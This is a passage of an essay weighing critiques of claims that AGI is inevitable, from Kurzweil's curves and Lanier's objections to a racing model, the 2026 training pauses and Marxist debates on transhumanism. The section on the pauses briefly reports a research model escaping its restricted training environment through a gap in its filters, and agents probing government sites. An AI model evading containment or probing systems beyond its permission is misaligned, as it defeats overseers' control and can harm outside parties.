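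## Progress presented as inevitable

Kurzweil predicts that people will connect their brains to the cloud during the 2030s, much as an astronomer would predict an eclipse. Critics call this naturalisation, because he presents the result of human choices as if it followed from a law of nature or history. Unlike an eclipse, a more powerful AI system comes only if a company buys the chips, pays for the electricity and starts the training run, and the people who run the company could decide not to.

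Kurzweil could be wrong about his law of accelerating returns and still be right that nobody will stop developing AI. Companies and countries might continue simply because they fear one another.

### One curve since the Big Bang

The law of accelerating returns is strongest as a claim about the price of computation. Kurzweil extends it back through tools, brains and DNA to the first atoms, placing the origin of cells and the integrated circuit on one curve. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) point out how much meaning he finds in this curve. He calls the growth of order "the ultimate story of our world", describes it as the purpose of technological change, and in a 2001 talk called the Singularity our "destiny".

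Gray's objection that natural selection has no goal also applies to Kurzweil's curve, which passes only through the ancestors of the people who build computers. A curve drawn through the ancestors of today's bacteria would be almost flat, although natural selection produced them too. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that bacteria are still the most typical form of life.

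The milestones on the curve pose a different problem because people choose them in hindsight and remember recent events in more detail. Suppose a compiler lists one milestone from 1,000 years ago, one from 500 years ago, one from 250, one from 125, and so on. The gaps shrink from 500 years to 250 to 125 because the compiler pays more attention to recent events, even though change has not sped up. A monk who made such a list in the year 1000 would have found the same apparent acceleration towards his own time. Kurzweil combined fifteen lists to answer the suspicion of cherry-picking, which removes the quirks of any one compiler but does not correct a bias towards recent events that all the compilers share.

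Even if the milestones are sound, the rate at which they arrive in a list like this has no fixed doubling time. The doubling time is 500 years at first, then 250, and it falls to ten years only about twenty years before the list ends. Technology clearly changed more in the twentieth century than in the tenth, but shrinking gaps between milestones don't show that the rate of change doubles every decade until 2100, as Kurzweil's forecast requires.

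### Lanier's dinosaurs

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (Lanier, 2000), Jaron Lanier similarly asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wanted. A pessimist could do the same with space flight by plotting Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions as a curve that heads towards zero.

Lanier accepts that exponential growth happens, but he thinks it is usually local and runs into a limit. He gives the example of dinosaurs, which grew larger and larger in an evolutionary arms race, and says a "Kurzweilosaurus" might have predicted that their descendants would soon be able to touch the moon. He also recalls that civil rights, women's liberation and gay rights followed one another so quickly in the 1960s that a moral singularity seemed due in about 1969, but it didn't arrive.

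Lanier's best example is a forecast from *Time* magazine in 1966. It predicted that by 2000 automation would have freed Americans from having to work, and each of them would receive a comfortable income just for being a citizen. Technology and productivity kept growing exponentially, but people kept working. Lanier's list of possible reasons includes the unequal distribution of wealth and a work ethic that had become part of law and habit.

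Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument*, on the website Edge, that adding more points only makes the exponential trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device from 1901 offered better value than the computers of 2001. He also limited his claim of exponential growth to the processing and movement of information. Transport had levelled off, he argued, because people could increasingly communicate instead of travelling. As for the dinosaurs, he wrote that being larger may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper and faster technology always has an advantage. He also said that one wrong forecast in a magazine doesn't discredit every discussion of trends.

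Kurzweil is right about computers. Anyone can look up what a machine cost and how fast it ran, and the answer doesn't depend on who picked the machine. But Lanier had asked about a theory of history, and the prices of calculators aren't evidence for a chart that also includes the Cambrian Explosion. Once the law is limited to information, it applies to ageing and nanobots only if medicine and manufacturing become information technologies, as Kurzweil expects. He also didn't address why the *Time* forecast failed even though the trend continued, which was that what people did with the gains depended on politics.

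### Curves that level off

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who supplied much of the data on milestones for Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, thinks Kurzweil fitted the wrong curve to the data. Modis holds that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit, so its growth follows an S-curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replied that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

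Early data can't settle this. The standard S-curve with a ceiling L is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

and long before the midpoint t₀ it is almost the same as the pure exponential Le^(k(t − t₀)). The S-curve falls short of the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling that growth has reached so far. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the difference is 1 per cent, which nobody could detect in a chart of old calculating machines. Someone who wants to know where growth will stop has to learn about the ceiling from another source, such as physics. Guessing it from the curve is risky, as Modis found when he estimated that internet use would settle at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put it at around 92 per cent in the United States, and still rising.

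In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess argues that exponential growth can't continue in practice. He takes Kurzweil to mean that one doubling of progress will take fourteen years, the next seven, and so on. Since 14 + 7 + 3½ + … never exceeds 28, progress would then become infinite within three decades. But Kurzweil's stated rule is a doubling every decade, which would make progress enormous but never infinite.

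Economists have a more damaging objection, which is that steady progress takes ever more research. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, halves about every thirteen years. Chips kept improving on schedule because companies came to employ roughly eighteen times as many researchers to improve them as in the early 1970s. Kurzweil does say that people put more resources into a successful technology, but then the smooth line on his chart depends on thousands of decisions to spend more, and progress would slow if people stopped making them.

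Rehak (2025) goes further in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, arguing that because society doesn't obey physical laws as weather does, projecting social data forward gives a true prediction only if the future repeats the past. His example is software for predicting where crimes would happen, which in some cases was right less than 1 per cent of the time. The argument is too broad, because plenty of social trends last for decades without any law behind them. For example, a forecaster who expects chips to get cheaper next year only needs to believe that chipmakers will keep trying to make them cheaper.

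### The telegraph and the end of history

Vincent Mosco, a Canadian scholar of communication, was less interested in whether the curves were right than in why people keep announcing the end of the world as they know it. Mosco (2002), in *From Here to Banality*, finds three myths in writing about computer networks:

- The end of history: a new epoch begins in which the old limits no longer apply. Mosco names Kurzweil here, because he expects people to outlive their bodies as software.
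- The end of geography: distance stops mattering, and so do borders.
- The end of politics: networks replace institutions, and the old struggles for power lose their point.

People had made these promises before. In 1858 the British ambassador toasted the transatlantic telegraph as a force for "peace and harmony throughout the world". The president of General Electric, which owned a large share of the radio business, expected radio to bring perpetual peace. *The New Republic* predicted that radio would restore direct democracy, but by 1927 it was complaining that radio "turns to propaganda as easily as the aeroplane turns to bombing". In the early 1970s a Washington think tank recommended cable television as a cure for urban riots. Each generation forgot what the last one had promised, which Mosco calls "historical amnesia".

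Mosco uses "myth" to mean more than a false belief. Myths help people cope with the contradictions of life, and they also affect policy. In his 2004 book *The Digital Sublime*, he adopts the idea that myths are "depoliticized speech" because they leave out the conflicts of a community's political life. In the 1990s, for example, Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab urged the Speaker of the US House of Representatives to evangelise for the information age and to help "(read: force)" other countries to deregulate their telephone companies. Mosco blames such myths for part of the telecommunications boom, which ended with the loss of half a million American jobs.

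Mosco's history is good evidence against promises that a new machine will bring peace or democracy, because many people have made such promises before and been wrong. It gives little reason to doubt that the machines themselves will work, since the telegraph did cross the Atlantic and radio did reach almost every home. Mosco even thinks electricity became most powerful after people stopped marvelling at it. Wegenstein notes that Mosco doesn't analyse the technology itself, and without doing so he can't say which machines will work.

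### Bostrom, Altman and a law from 1904

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, compared arguments about whether AI will transform society. They sort writers into "transformationalists", who expect it to, and "skeptics", who don't, and divide each camp by how certain its members claim to be. They class Kurzweil and Vinge as strong transformationalists, because both consider the transformation inevitable, and Bostrom as a weak one. In 2009 Bostrom named two conditions for the transformation, that present trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible, and he thought both likely but not certain.

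The oldest case these critics cite is the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal output was doubling, and he later extended the law to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The prediction failed, though his date could generously be read as anticipating the decade of AI.

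Fisher and Severini find that later writers kept the structure of Kurzweil's argument but dropped its cosmic language. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything" and a future that was "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), sometimes attributes the growth to incentives and costs and sometimes treats "technology" as if it grew by itself. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relies instead on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that these surveys were biased towards the Singularity because believers were more likely to answer. Only 31 per cent of those approached responded, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run.

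The suspicion about the surveys is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the answers were wrong. Fisher and Severini also demand too much of the forecasters. They say that anyone who expects AGI soon must argue that history follows a stable long-run pattern and that technology will keep growing exponentially. But someone could expect AGI soon because of how AI systems have improved over the past five years, without holding any view about long-run history.

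The critics are more convincing when they describe the effects of believing that AGI is inevitable. If powerful competitors all think AGI is coming, each has a reason to build it first, and their rush to do so may bring it about. This is the self-fulfilling belief that Geuss described.

### Two essays by chief executives

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) is a close reading of two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett treats them as attempts to create a sociotechnical imaginary and finds the same four moves in both.

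1. The author declines to be a prophet and then prophesies. Amodei dislikes AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan.
2. He presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the Industrial Age in a sentence, and then describes a path to the Intelligence Age "paved with compute, energy, and human will".
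3. He mentions the risks without letting them change the conclusion. "It will not be an entirely positive story", Altman writes, "but the upside is so tremendous" that people must find a way through.
4. He makes his company seem necessary without mentioning that it is a business.

Barkett calls the second move teleological naturalisation. Because two rivals with different styles and attitudes to risk make the same moves, Barkett concludes that their position at the head of the field partly explains the pattern. Supporting this would take essays by people in other positions, since if a novelist or a retired professor who expects AGI made the same four moves, position would not explain them. Barkett acknowledges having no comparable case to set against these two, and that the method can't show whether any reader found the essays convincing.

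Some of the readings are also strained. Altman sums up the research behind modern AI as "deep learning worked", and Barkett objects that this removes the people who chose to invest in it. But those people only chose to try deep learning, and whether it worked was not up to them. Amodei writes, in his most teleological sentence, that humanity "was already headed" towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". This is a qualified claim about politics, and it doesn't imply that AGI has to arrive. Altman's path also depends on "human will", so it isn't inevitable in the way an eclipse is.

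### Will happen, or can't be stopped

Much of this argument is confused because "inevitable" can mean that something will happen, that it will happen unless someone stops it, or that it cannot be stopped.

Altman's essay mostly makes plain predictions, such as that in a few decades "we will be able to do things that would have seemed like magic". Bostrom makes a more cautious prediction when he gives a probability. Predicting what people will do doesn't deny that they have a choice. For example, it is safe to predict that the bakeries will open tomorrow, even though every baker could choose not to open.

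Others who predict the same thing want to prevent or delay it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic writes, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei therefore assumes that people can control the pace. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group that forecasts AI progress, goes further. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the group that the best course is "to pause AI R&D as soon as possible" and then negotiate with China.

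Only the claim that nobody can stop AI is naturalisation in the full sense. Altman made this claim in 2021, using the word "unstoppable". Kurzweil made it in January 2020, in a remark that *Responses to contrarianism in AI* quotes: "You can't stop the river of advances." He compared ethical debates to stones in a stream and said that nobody had seen these technologies "held up for one week" by any such debate.

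Several positions fall in between. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an earlier AI Futures Project plan based on the assumption that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he must mean that stopping is infeasible for the world rather than for his company. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Donald Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". This was a refusal to slow down, which presupposes that slowing down is possible.

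### The argument from competition

The best reason to think that AI is close to inevitable is competition, which requires no law of history. Vinge argued in 1993 that any country that forbade such machines would leave them to someone else. Anthropic has said much the same about companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is".

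A model of two companies, each deciding whether to race or slow down, shows how this works and when it fails. The illustrative numbers below give each outcome's value to one company, first when being the only one to race is very profitable, and then when racing is also dangerous for the company that races.

| Outcome | Racing alone pays | Racing alone is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
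| It slows down and its rival races | 1 | 1 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |

When racing alone is worth more than slowing down together, a company does better by racing whether its rival slows down (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3 each. This outcome doesn't require anyone to believe in destiny or misunderstand anything. Only an outside force, such as a law that binds both companies, changes it.

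When racing alone is dangerous, the company does best by doing what its rival does. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p + (1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Slowing down is better if p is more than two-thirds. A company convinced that nobody will slow down will therefore race, and so will a rival that thinks the same way. Their belief in inevitability then leaves both worse off than if they had slowed down, and inspections that let each company check on the other could be enough to end the race.

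Critics can fairly reply that competition is itself a product of human decisions. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and points out that regulation changes what a market rewards. That answers the argument from competition within one country, but it is less persuasive between countries, since no government can regulate both the United States and China, and a treaty needs both to agree. The argument shows that stopping is difficult and that one company can't do it for everyone, but not that stopping is impossible.

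### The pauses of 2026

Two of the leading companies did slow down in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in late September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the decision to an escape on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filters around its restricted training environment. Condon counts the pause as the company's second in three months, and OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, during the pause. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

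In November, without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader there wondered whether the company had merely reached a natural gap between training runs.

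Critics of naturalisation can cite these decisions as evidence that people control training runs and can stop them. Anthropic also provided a counterexample to Kurzweil's remark about technologies that nobody had held up for one week when it delayed a training run by at least six weeks to meet a higher safety standard.

People who expect superintelligence soon can point to how little difference this made. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six weeks Anthropic gave up delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the time given up. A delay this short would not change a forecast for 2045, though the group thinks the estimate is slightly low.

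But the number is small largely because Anthropic postponed only one training run while its other research continued. The same group estimates that if Anthropic didn't use each new model for AI research for its first 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as law, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from one forecasting model and are very uncertain, but they suggest that restrictions can slow progress.

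The pauses are a weak test of the argument from competition, because the companies could withstand both and neither required a rival to stop as well. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had raised the idea of a joint pause with other laboratories at a staff meeting in September. Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. By early December, the leading companies had not tried a joint pause long enough for one of them to lose its lead.

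## Capitalism and the interests the forecasts serve

The executives who can pause a training run are also among those who will profit if it succeeds. Critics on the left therefore ask who gains when investors, workers and governments believe superintelligence is coming. Most answer that the belief brings technology companies money and political favour, and makes everyone else more willing to accept the power those companies hold. In Geuss's terms, this criticism is about the belief's function, and showing who gains from the belief doesn't prove it.

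### The Californian Ideology

"The Californian Ideology" (1995), by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron of the University of Westminster, is the best-known early version of this criticism. It argues that a shared faith in technology allowed people on the American West Coast to combine the counterculture of the 1960s with the free-market economics of the Reagan years. Former hippies expected computer networks to free people from big business, while conservatives thought the same networks would free business from the state, so the magazine *Wired* could appeal to both groups.

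Barbrook and Cameron thought both groups had forgotten where the technology came from. The American government had paid for much of early computing and the internet, largely through the military budget, and unpaid amateurs had contributed much of the rest. They also noted that many West Coast writers admired Thomas Jefferson, who wrote about liberty while slaves worked his estate. Silicon Valley's well-paid engineers, they argued, similarly relied on poorer and mostly non-white Californians for factory work, farm labour and childcare.

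Only a small part of the essay deals with transhumanism. It mentions the Extropians, a Californian group who wanted to overcome every biological limit, and treats their hope of becoming living machines as an extreme case of a common wish to escape from society. Robots seemed to offer a way out of Jefferson's difficulty, since they could serve people without anyone being enslaved. Barbrook and Cameron answered that people would always have to invent, build and maintain the robots. Good had argued the opposite, and Barbrook and Cameron gave no reason to think that machines could never do this work.

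Louis Rossetto, who edited *Wired*, replied that complaining about unequal access to computers in 1995 was like complaining about unequal access to television in 1948. His reply is fair about access but doesn't address who does the work or who paid for the research. The label "Californian" also suits the later AI companies better than the original forecasters. Good was British, Moravec worked in Pittsburgh, and Kurzweil built his companies near Boston.

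### From better societies to better bodies

"Unfit for the Future?" (2018), by the HEC Montréal sociologist Nicolas Le Dévédec, traces the idea of human perfectibility from the Enlightenment to transhumanism. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who made the word "perfectibility" famous in 1755, used it to mean people's capacity to change themselves, for better or worse. What they became depended heavily on the society they lived in, so improving people was a political task. Le Dévédec argues that transhumanists still hope to improve people, but want to adapt their bodies to the world as it is instead of changing society to suit them, as Enlightenment thinkers wanted to do.

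Steinhoff (2021), in *The Oppression of Nature and the Latent Transhumanism of Marxism*, quotes two transhumanists who saw limits to social reform. Bostrom wrote that education and "creating a fairer and better society" could achieve only so much. The British philosopher David Pearce wrote that not even "radical social engineering" could overcome biological reality. In a more concrete case, Matthew Liao, Anders Sandberg and Rebecca Roache suggested in 2012 that people might help the climate by having physically smaller children or taking a drug that made meat repulsive.

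Whether this is a mistake depends on the problem. If employees take stimulants because their workload is impossible, a smaller workload would be a better remedy. But Bostrom and Pearce are right that reforming working hours will not stop cells from ageing. Condorcet, writing in the 1790s, saw no conflict between social and biological improvement. Noonan (2021) recounts in *Marxist Transhumanism?* that Condorcet expected people to overthrow tyranny and make peace first, and then to use the energy this released to lengthen life without any assignable limit.

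### Three values under advanced capitalism

Alexander Thomas, who teaches at the University of East London, makes the most detailed case. He takes his standard from Max More and Natasha Vita-More, two founders of modern transhumanism, who wrote in 2013 that it needs inclusivity, plurality and "continuous questioning of our knowledge". Thomas thinks none of these values could survive if technology keeps developing under the present economic system, which he calls advanced capitalism. He invents a concept to explain why each would fail.

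| Professed value | Thomas's concept | Why he expects the value to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous questioning of knowledge | Data totalitarianism | Companies gather the knowledge that helps them predict and steer people, and keep their methods secret |
| Plurality | Transcendent conformity | Competition pushes everyone towards the same enhancements |
| Inclusivity | Systemic dehumanisation | Automation and unequal access leave many people with no economic value |

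Thomas's account of data totalitarianism relies on Shoshana Zuboff's concept of surveillance capitalism. Companies such as Google record what people do, turn the records into predictions and sell these to advertisers. Advertisers pay more for better predictions, and the surest way to predict what people will do is to influence it, so the companies begin to shape behaviour as well. Thomas adds an argument from John Cheney-Lippold, a scholar of digital culture, that an algorithm's categories only need to be useful to the people who own it. A program may class someone as a woman because of the websites they visit, and it doesn't matter to the advertiser whether this is correct. In Thomas's starkest example, American forces have targeted telephones in the hope that the right person was holding them.

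Thomas sees the same outlook in transhumanists who treat life as code they could edit with enough data. He uses "totalitarianism" to describe an ambition for total control, which he thinks will fail because new technology makes society more complicated and gives hostile states and fraudsters new ways to disrupt it. Most of his evidence concerns advertising and surveillance, and companies would probably have collected the same data even if nobody had proposed uploading minds.

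Transcendent conformity is a better argument against transhumanists, because they value choice so highly. They defend "morphological freedom", each person's right to modify his or her body or leave it alone. Thomas replies that competition between workers, companies and states will force many of these choices on people. Suppose half the applicants for a job take a drug that lets them work sixteen hours a day. The other half will have to take it too, and once they all do, nobody has an advantage and everyone works sixteen hours. This applies only to enhancements that people want in order to get ahead of one another. A treatment that prevents cancer, for example, is just as valuable to each person when everyone else has had it.

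Systemic dehumanisation is the gravest of Thomas's three charges. If machines do most of the work and only the rich can afford enhancement, society might divide into what Thomas, borrowing from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, calls "Gods and the useless". He argues that the word "enhancement" already implies a ranking of people, and he fears that those at the bottom could become so worthless to the economy that genocide would be possible. Yet Thomas also endorses the view of Dan McQuillan, another British critic, that "There's no actual intelligence in artificial intelligence." These positions are compatible only if machines can replace most workers without being intelligent, in which case forecasters who predicted that replacement would be right about what matters to workers.

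Thomas draws his own ethics partly from Adorno, including the idea that every use of reason contains a "germ of regression", so people have to criticise their own reasoning as well as the superstitions it replaces. He also adopts Adorno's negative approach to morality, in which people may not know what a good life would be but can recognise inhuman treatment and resist it. From this Thomas derives a precautionary attitude to enhancement, which he calls "Virtual Relational Anthropaporia". (The last word combines the Greek for "human being" and "unresolved puzzle".) Unlike some opponents of transhumanism, he doesn't defend a fixed human nature. He would count something as an enhancement if it made people more compassionate, rather than stronger or cleverer.

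This advice is humane but does not settle the main dispute, since a transhumanist could say that dying of old age is inhuman and ought to be resisted. The immanent critique is also narrower than it seems. More and Vita-More professed the three values on behalf of transhumanists, a label that Kurzweil declines. Thomas's conclusion concerns these values under advanced capitalism, so someone could accept all of it and respond by changing the economy and keeping the enhancements.

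### How the promise of AGI raises money

Thomas calls transhumanism "a useful narrative for advanced capitalism" because investors pay now for profits they expect later, and the transhumanist future promises enormous ones. Three more recent critics apply this idea to the AI industry.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, devoted a chapter of its 2025 annual report to what it calls AGI mythology. It describes AGI as "the argument to end all arguments", because a machine that will solve everything takes priority over any other use of money. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued that people are not set up to cooperate on climate change, so it is better to build the data centres and let AGI solve the problem. The institute says that the promise of AGI also has a "market-preserving function". As long as AGI seems close, investors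 keep paying for the chips and data centres that only a handful of companies can afford, which keeps those companies dominant.

An older episode supports part of this account. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative that was supposed to bring broad advances in AI, partly because it feared Japan would achieve them first. The institute says everyone now regards the programme as a failure even by its own goals. The promised advances attracted funding, but the funding did not last once the results disappointed.

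In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes how belief in AGI and investment in it might reinforce each other. Investors put money into AI companies because AGI seems near. Researchers then join the companies because that is where the money is, universities open centres to study the coming machines, and governments avoid regulating their national champions. All this activity, he says, makes AGI seem nearer still. He also thinks the usual forecast of five to twenty years is suspiciously convenient, because it is close enough to justify huge investments and far enough away that nobody has to answer for it yet. But Good and Vinge, who had no investors to please, also expected such machines within a few decades.

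In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a survey of AI speculation, the Belgrade artist and researcher Grba (2025) blames a culture of "fake it 'till you make it" in which companies profit from vague terms. He is particularly good on the verb "solve", and quotes a speaker who said that if AI could help people understand mathematics, "we can solve the economy of the world". But a country's economy is partly a dispute over who gets what, which mathematics can't settle.

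Contracts and fundraising provide firmer evidence than essays, because the people involved have to say what they mean by AGI and what it is worth to them. In 2019, Altman told an audience that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money, and that it planned to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to earn a return for investors. The company later advised investors in writing to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could say what role money would play after AGI, and they still invested. Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $30 billion in March 2025, according to a newspaper report cited by the AI Now Institute. It had no product on sale and said that its first would be a safe superintelligence. Its investors were also paying for the reputation of its founder, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, but they can hardly have ignored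 what he said he would build.

The institute also cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer at the time, defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits. Profits depend on sales and competition as well as ability, so a mediocre machine might meet this definition and a brilliant one might not. The agreement originally excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft was allowed to use, which gave OpenAI a reason to say that AGI had arrived and Microsoft a reason to deny it. In October 2025, the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any such announcement. Their opposing incentives show that "capital" doesn't have a single interest in the forecast, even among its largest beneficiaries.

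### Believers before the money

O'Sullivan's account is a plausible version of the feedback mechanism that Elster demanded. But the belief survived when the profit disappeared, which it should not have done if profit sustains it. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, just as investors and the American military were giving up on AI. The Extropians started their magazine the same year. In 1973, the futurist later known as FM-2030 had published a manifesto against accepting any human limit as permanent. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, treats him as an important influence on later transhumanists. None of these people had an AI company to promote, and O'Sullivan himself traces the idea of superintelligence back to the 1950s.

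Money may still explain how a belief shared by a few hundred enthusiasts reached the boards of the world's largest companies. The early history of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, shows one way this could happen. Shane Legg, one of its founders, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, when the subject could easily have harmed his career. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz describes how Legg and his colleague Demis Hassabis went to the Singularity Summit, a conference Kurzweil had helped start, to meet the investor Peter Thiel, one of its backers. Thiel's fund invested in DeepMind, and Google bought the company in 2014. Profit didn't give Legg his belief, but an investor who took the Singularity seriously chose founders who did too. After that they had the means to hire and persuade others, and their view spread in much the same way as that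 of Elster's French criminologists.

One case can't show how common this is. A critic would have to compare founders of similar ability who did and did not talk about superintelligence, and see whether the talk brought in more money, which none of these critics does. They would also have to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the products, since a bank may pay for help with its software because it wants the software to work, without having any view about 2045.

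O'Sullivan's best example complicates his argument. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, whose duty was to humanity rather than to shareholders, dismissed Altman because it didn't think he had been candid. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, hundreds of employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan concludes that people use the rhetoric of superintelligence to serve power and drop it when it gets in the way of profit. This is a reasonable reading, particularly as many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. But if Microsoft's money and the employees' shares decided the matter, Altman's power depended very little on anyone's belief in salvation by machine, and critics who call the forecasts ideology need that belief to help explain such power.

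### Transhumanists on the left

James Hughes accepts much of what the critics say about who will benefit. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued that democratic governments should test enhancement technologies for safety and make the safe ones available to everyone through public health care. He also favoured a guaranteed income as machines took over more work. Transhumanists like him call themselves technoprogressives. They are not a fringe of the movement. *Transhumanism and Marxism* (Steinhoff, 2014) cites the 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 47 per cent of members placed themselves on the left.

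Thomas acknowledges the technoprogressives and agrees that powerful new technologies require different social relations, but in the later article he replies that they are not the transhumanists who matter. He thinks the billionaires of Silicon Valley have taken from transhumanism a politics of hierarchy and of "exit", meaning the wish to leave shared problems behind by rocket, in a bunker, or by escaping ageing, death "or more prosaically, taxes". Thomas and the survey are probably both right, since members of an association can lean left while most of the money comes from people who don't. Hughes has shown that someone can want longer lives and cleverer machines without wanting the present distribution of wealth, but his programme needs governments willing to pay for it.

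Some Marxists go further than Hughes. In *Marxist Transhumanism or Transhumanist Marxism?* (2021), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *New Proposals*, Steinhoff and Kjøsen argue that Marxism and transhumanism are opponents only by historical accident. They agree with the critics that recent transhumanism has been deeply pro-capitalist, and point out that Kurzweil, who expects the Singularity to transform even death, still thinks people will need "business models" afterwards. But early in the twentieth century, the best-known advocates of remaking the human body were socialists. Besides Bernal, they mention the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane and Alexander Bogdanov, a Bolshevik physician who hoped that exchanging blood would rejuvenate people.

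In his own article for the issue, Steinhoff argues that Marxists ought to be transhumanists. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Marxists deny that capitalism is natural. When Adam Smith said that people have an inborn tendency to trade, they replied that history had produced it.
2. Marx held that people suffer because of nature as well as because of society, since they have bodies that need things from outside.
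3. Marxists fight the suffering that society causes but mostly accept old age and death as facts of nature.
4. Nobody can draw a permanent line between what is natural and what is social. Society already affects how and when people die, and it may affect this far more in 500 years.
5. Marxists should therefore treat nature as an oppressor, alongside capital and religion.

Leon Trotsky had said something similar in the 1920s. He thought it absurd that people should stop crawling before "God, kings and capital" only to submit to the laws of heredity. Steinhoff draws most effectively on Sebastiano Timpanaro, an Italian Marxist who didn't believe anyone would ever defeat ageing. Some of Timpanaro's comrades said that under communism people would no longer mind growing old. He answered that if people could learn not to mind suffering, they could learn not to mind capitalism either.

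Steinhoff has turned the charge of naturalisation against Marxists, arguing that they treat death as a law of nature when it may one day depend on human decisions. But his fourth step doesn't fully support this argument, because doctors and wars can affect when people die without it following that any society could prevent death. He can fairly say that nobody knows where the limit is, which justifies research but gives little reason to expect success.

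Jeff Noonan, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, rejects the whole project in the same issue, although he takes the forecast more seriously than most critics do and thinks science can no longer rule out a superintelligent computer. He objects to making one the aim of socialism for three reasons. First, socialism is a way of sharing scarce resources among beings who have needs, and would have no purpose without them. Second, people who lack food or housing need help tomorrow, but he expects a divine machine to take longer than decades and probably longer than centuries. Third, a superintelligence would have no reason to care about human pleasures and might remove people as a nuisance. These reasons rest on his view that people are held together by their need for one another, so freeing them from all need would destroy the human "in order to save the human".

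Noonan's argument about timing depends on the forecasters being wrong about the date. If a superintelligence could arrive within twenty years, it would matter to people who need help now, and socialists would have to decide what to do about it. He also wins part of the argument by definition, because he counts only people who want to leave the body and its needs behind as transhumanists. He regards those who want less, including Hughes, as old-fashioned humanists, so his disagreement with Hughes is much smaller than his title suggests. Noonan and Steinhoff also agree about the future they most want to avoid, in which a small class owns machines that satisfy its every wish and nobody needs the rest of humanity.

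### The forecast and the owners

That shared fear is also a forecast. Like Thomas's systemic dehumanisation, it resembles Kurzweil's first claim, that machines will match people at most intellectual work. An economy can make most workers superfluous only if machines are good enough to replace them, so these critics have a stronger case if Kurzweil is right about the machines.

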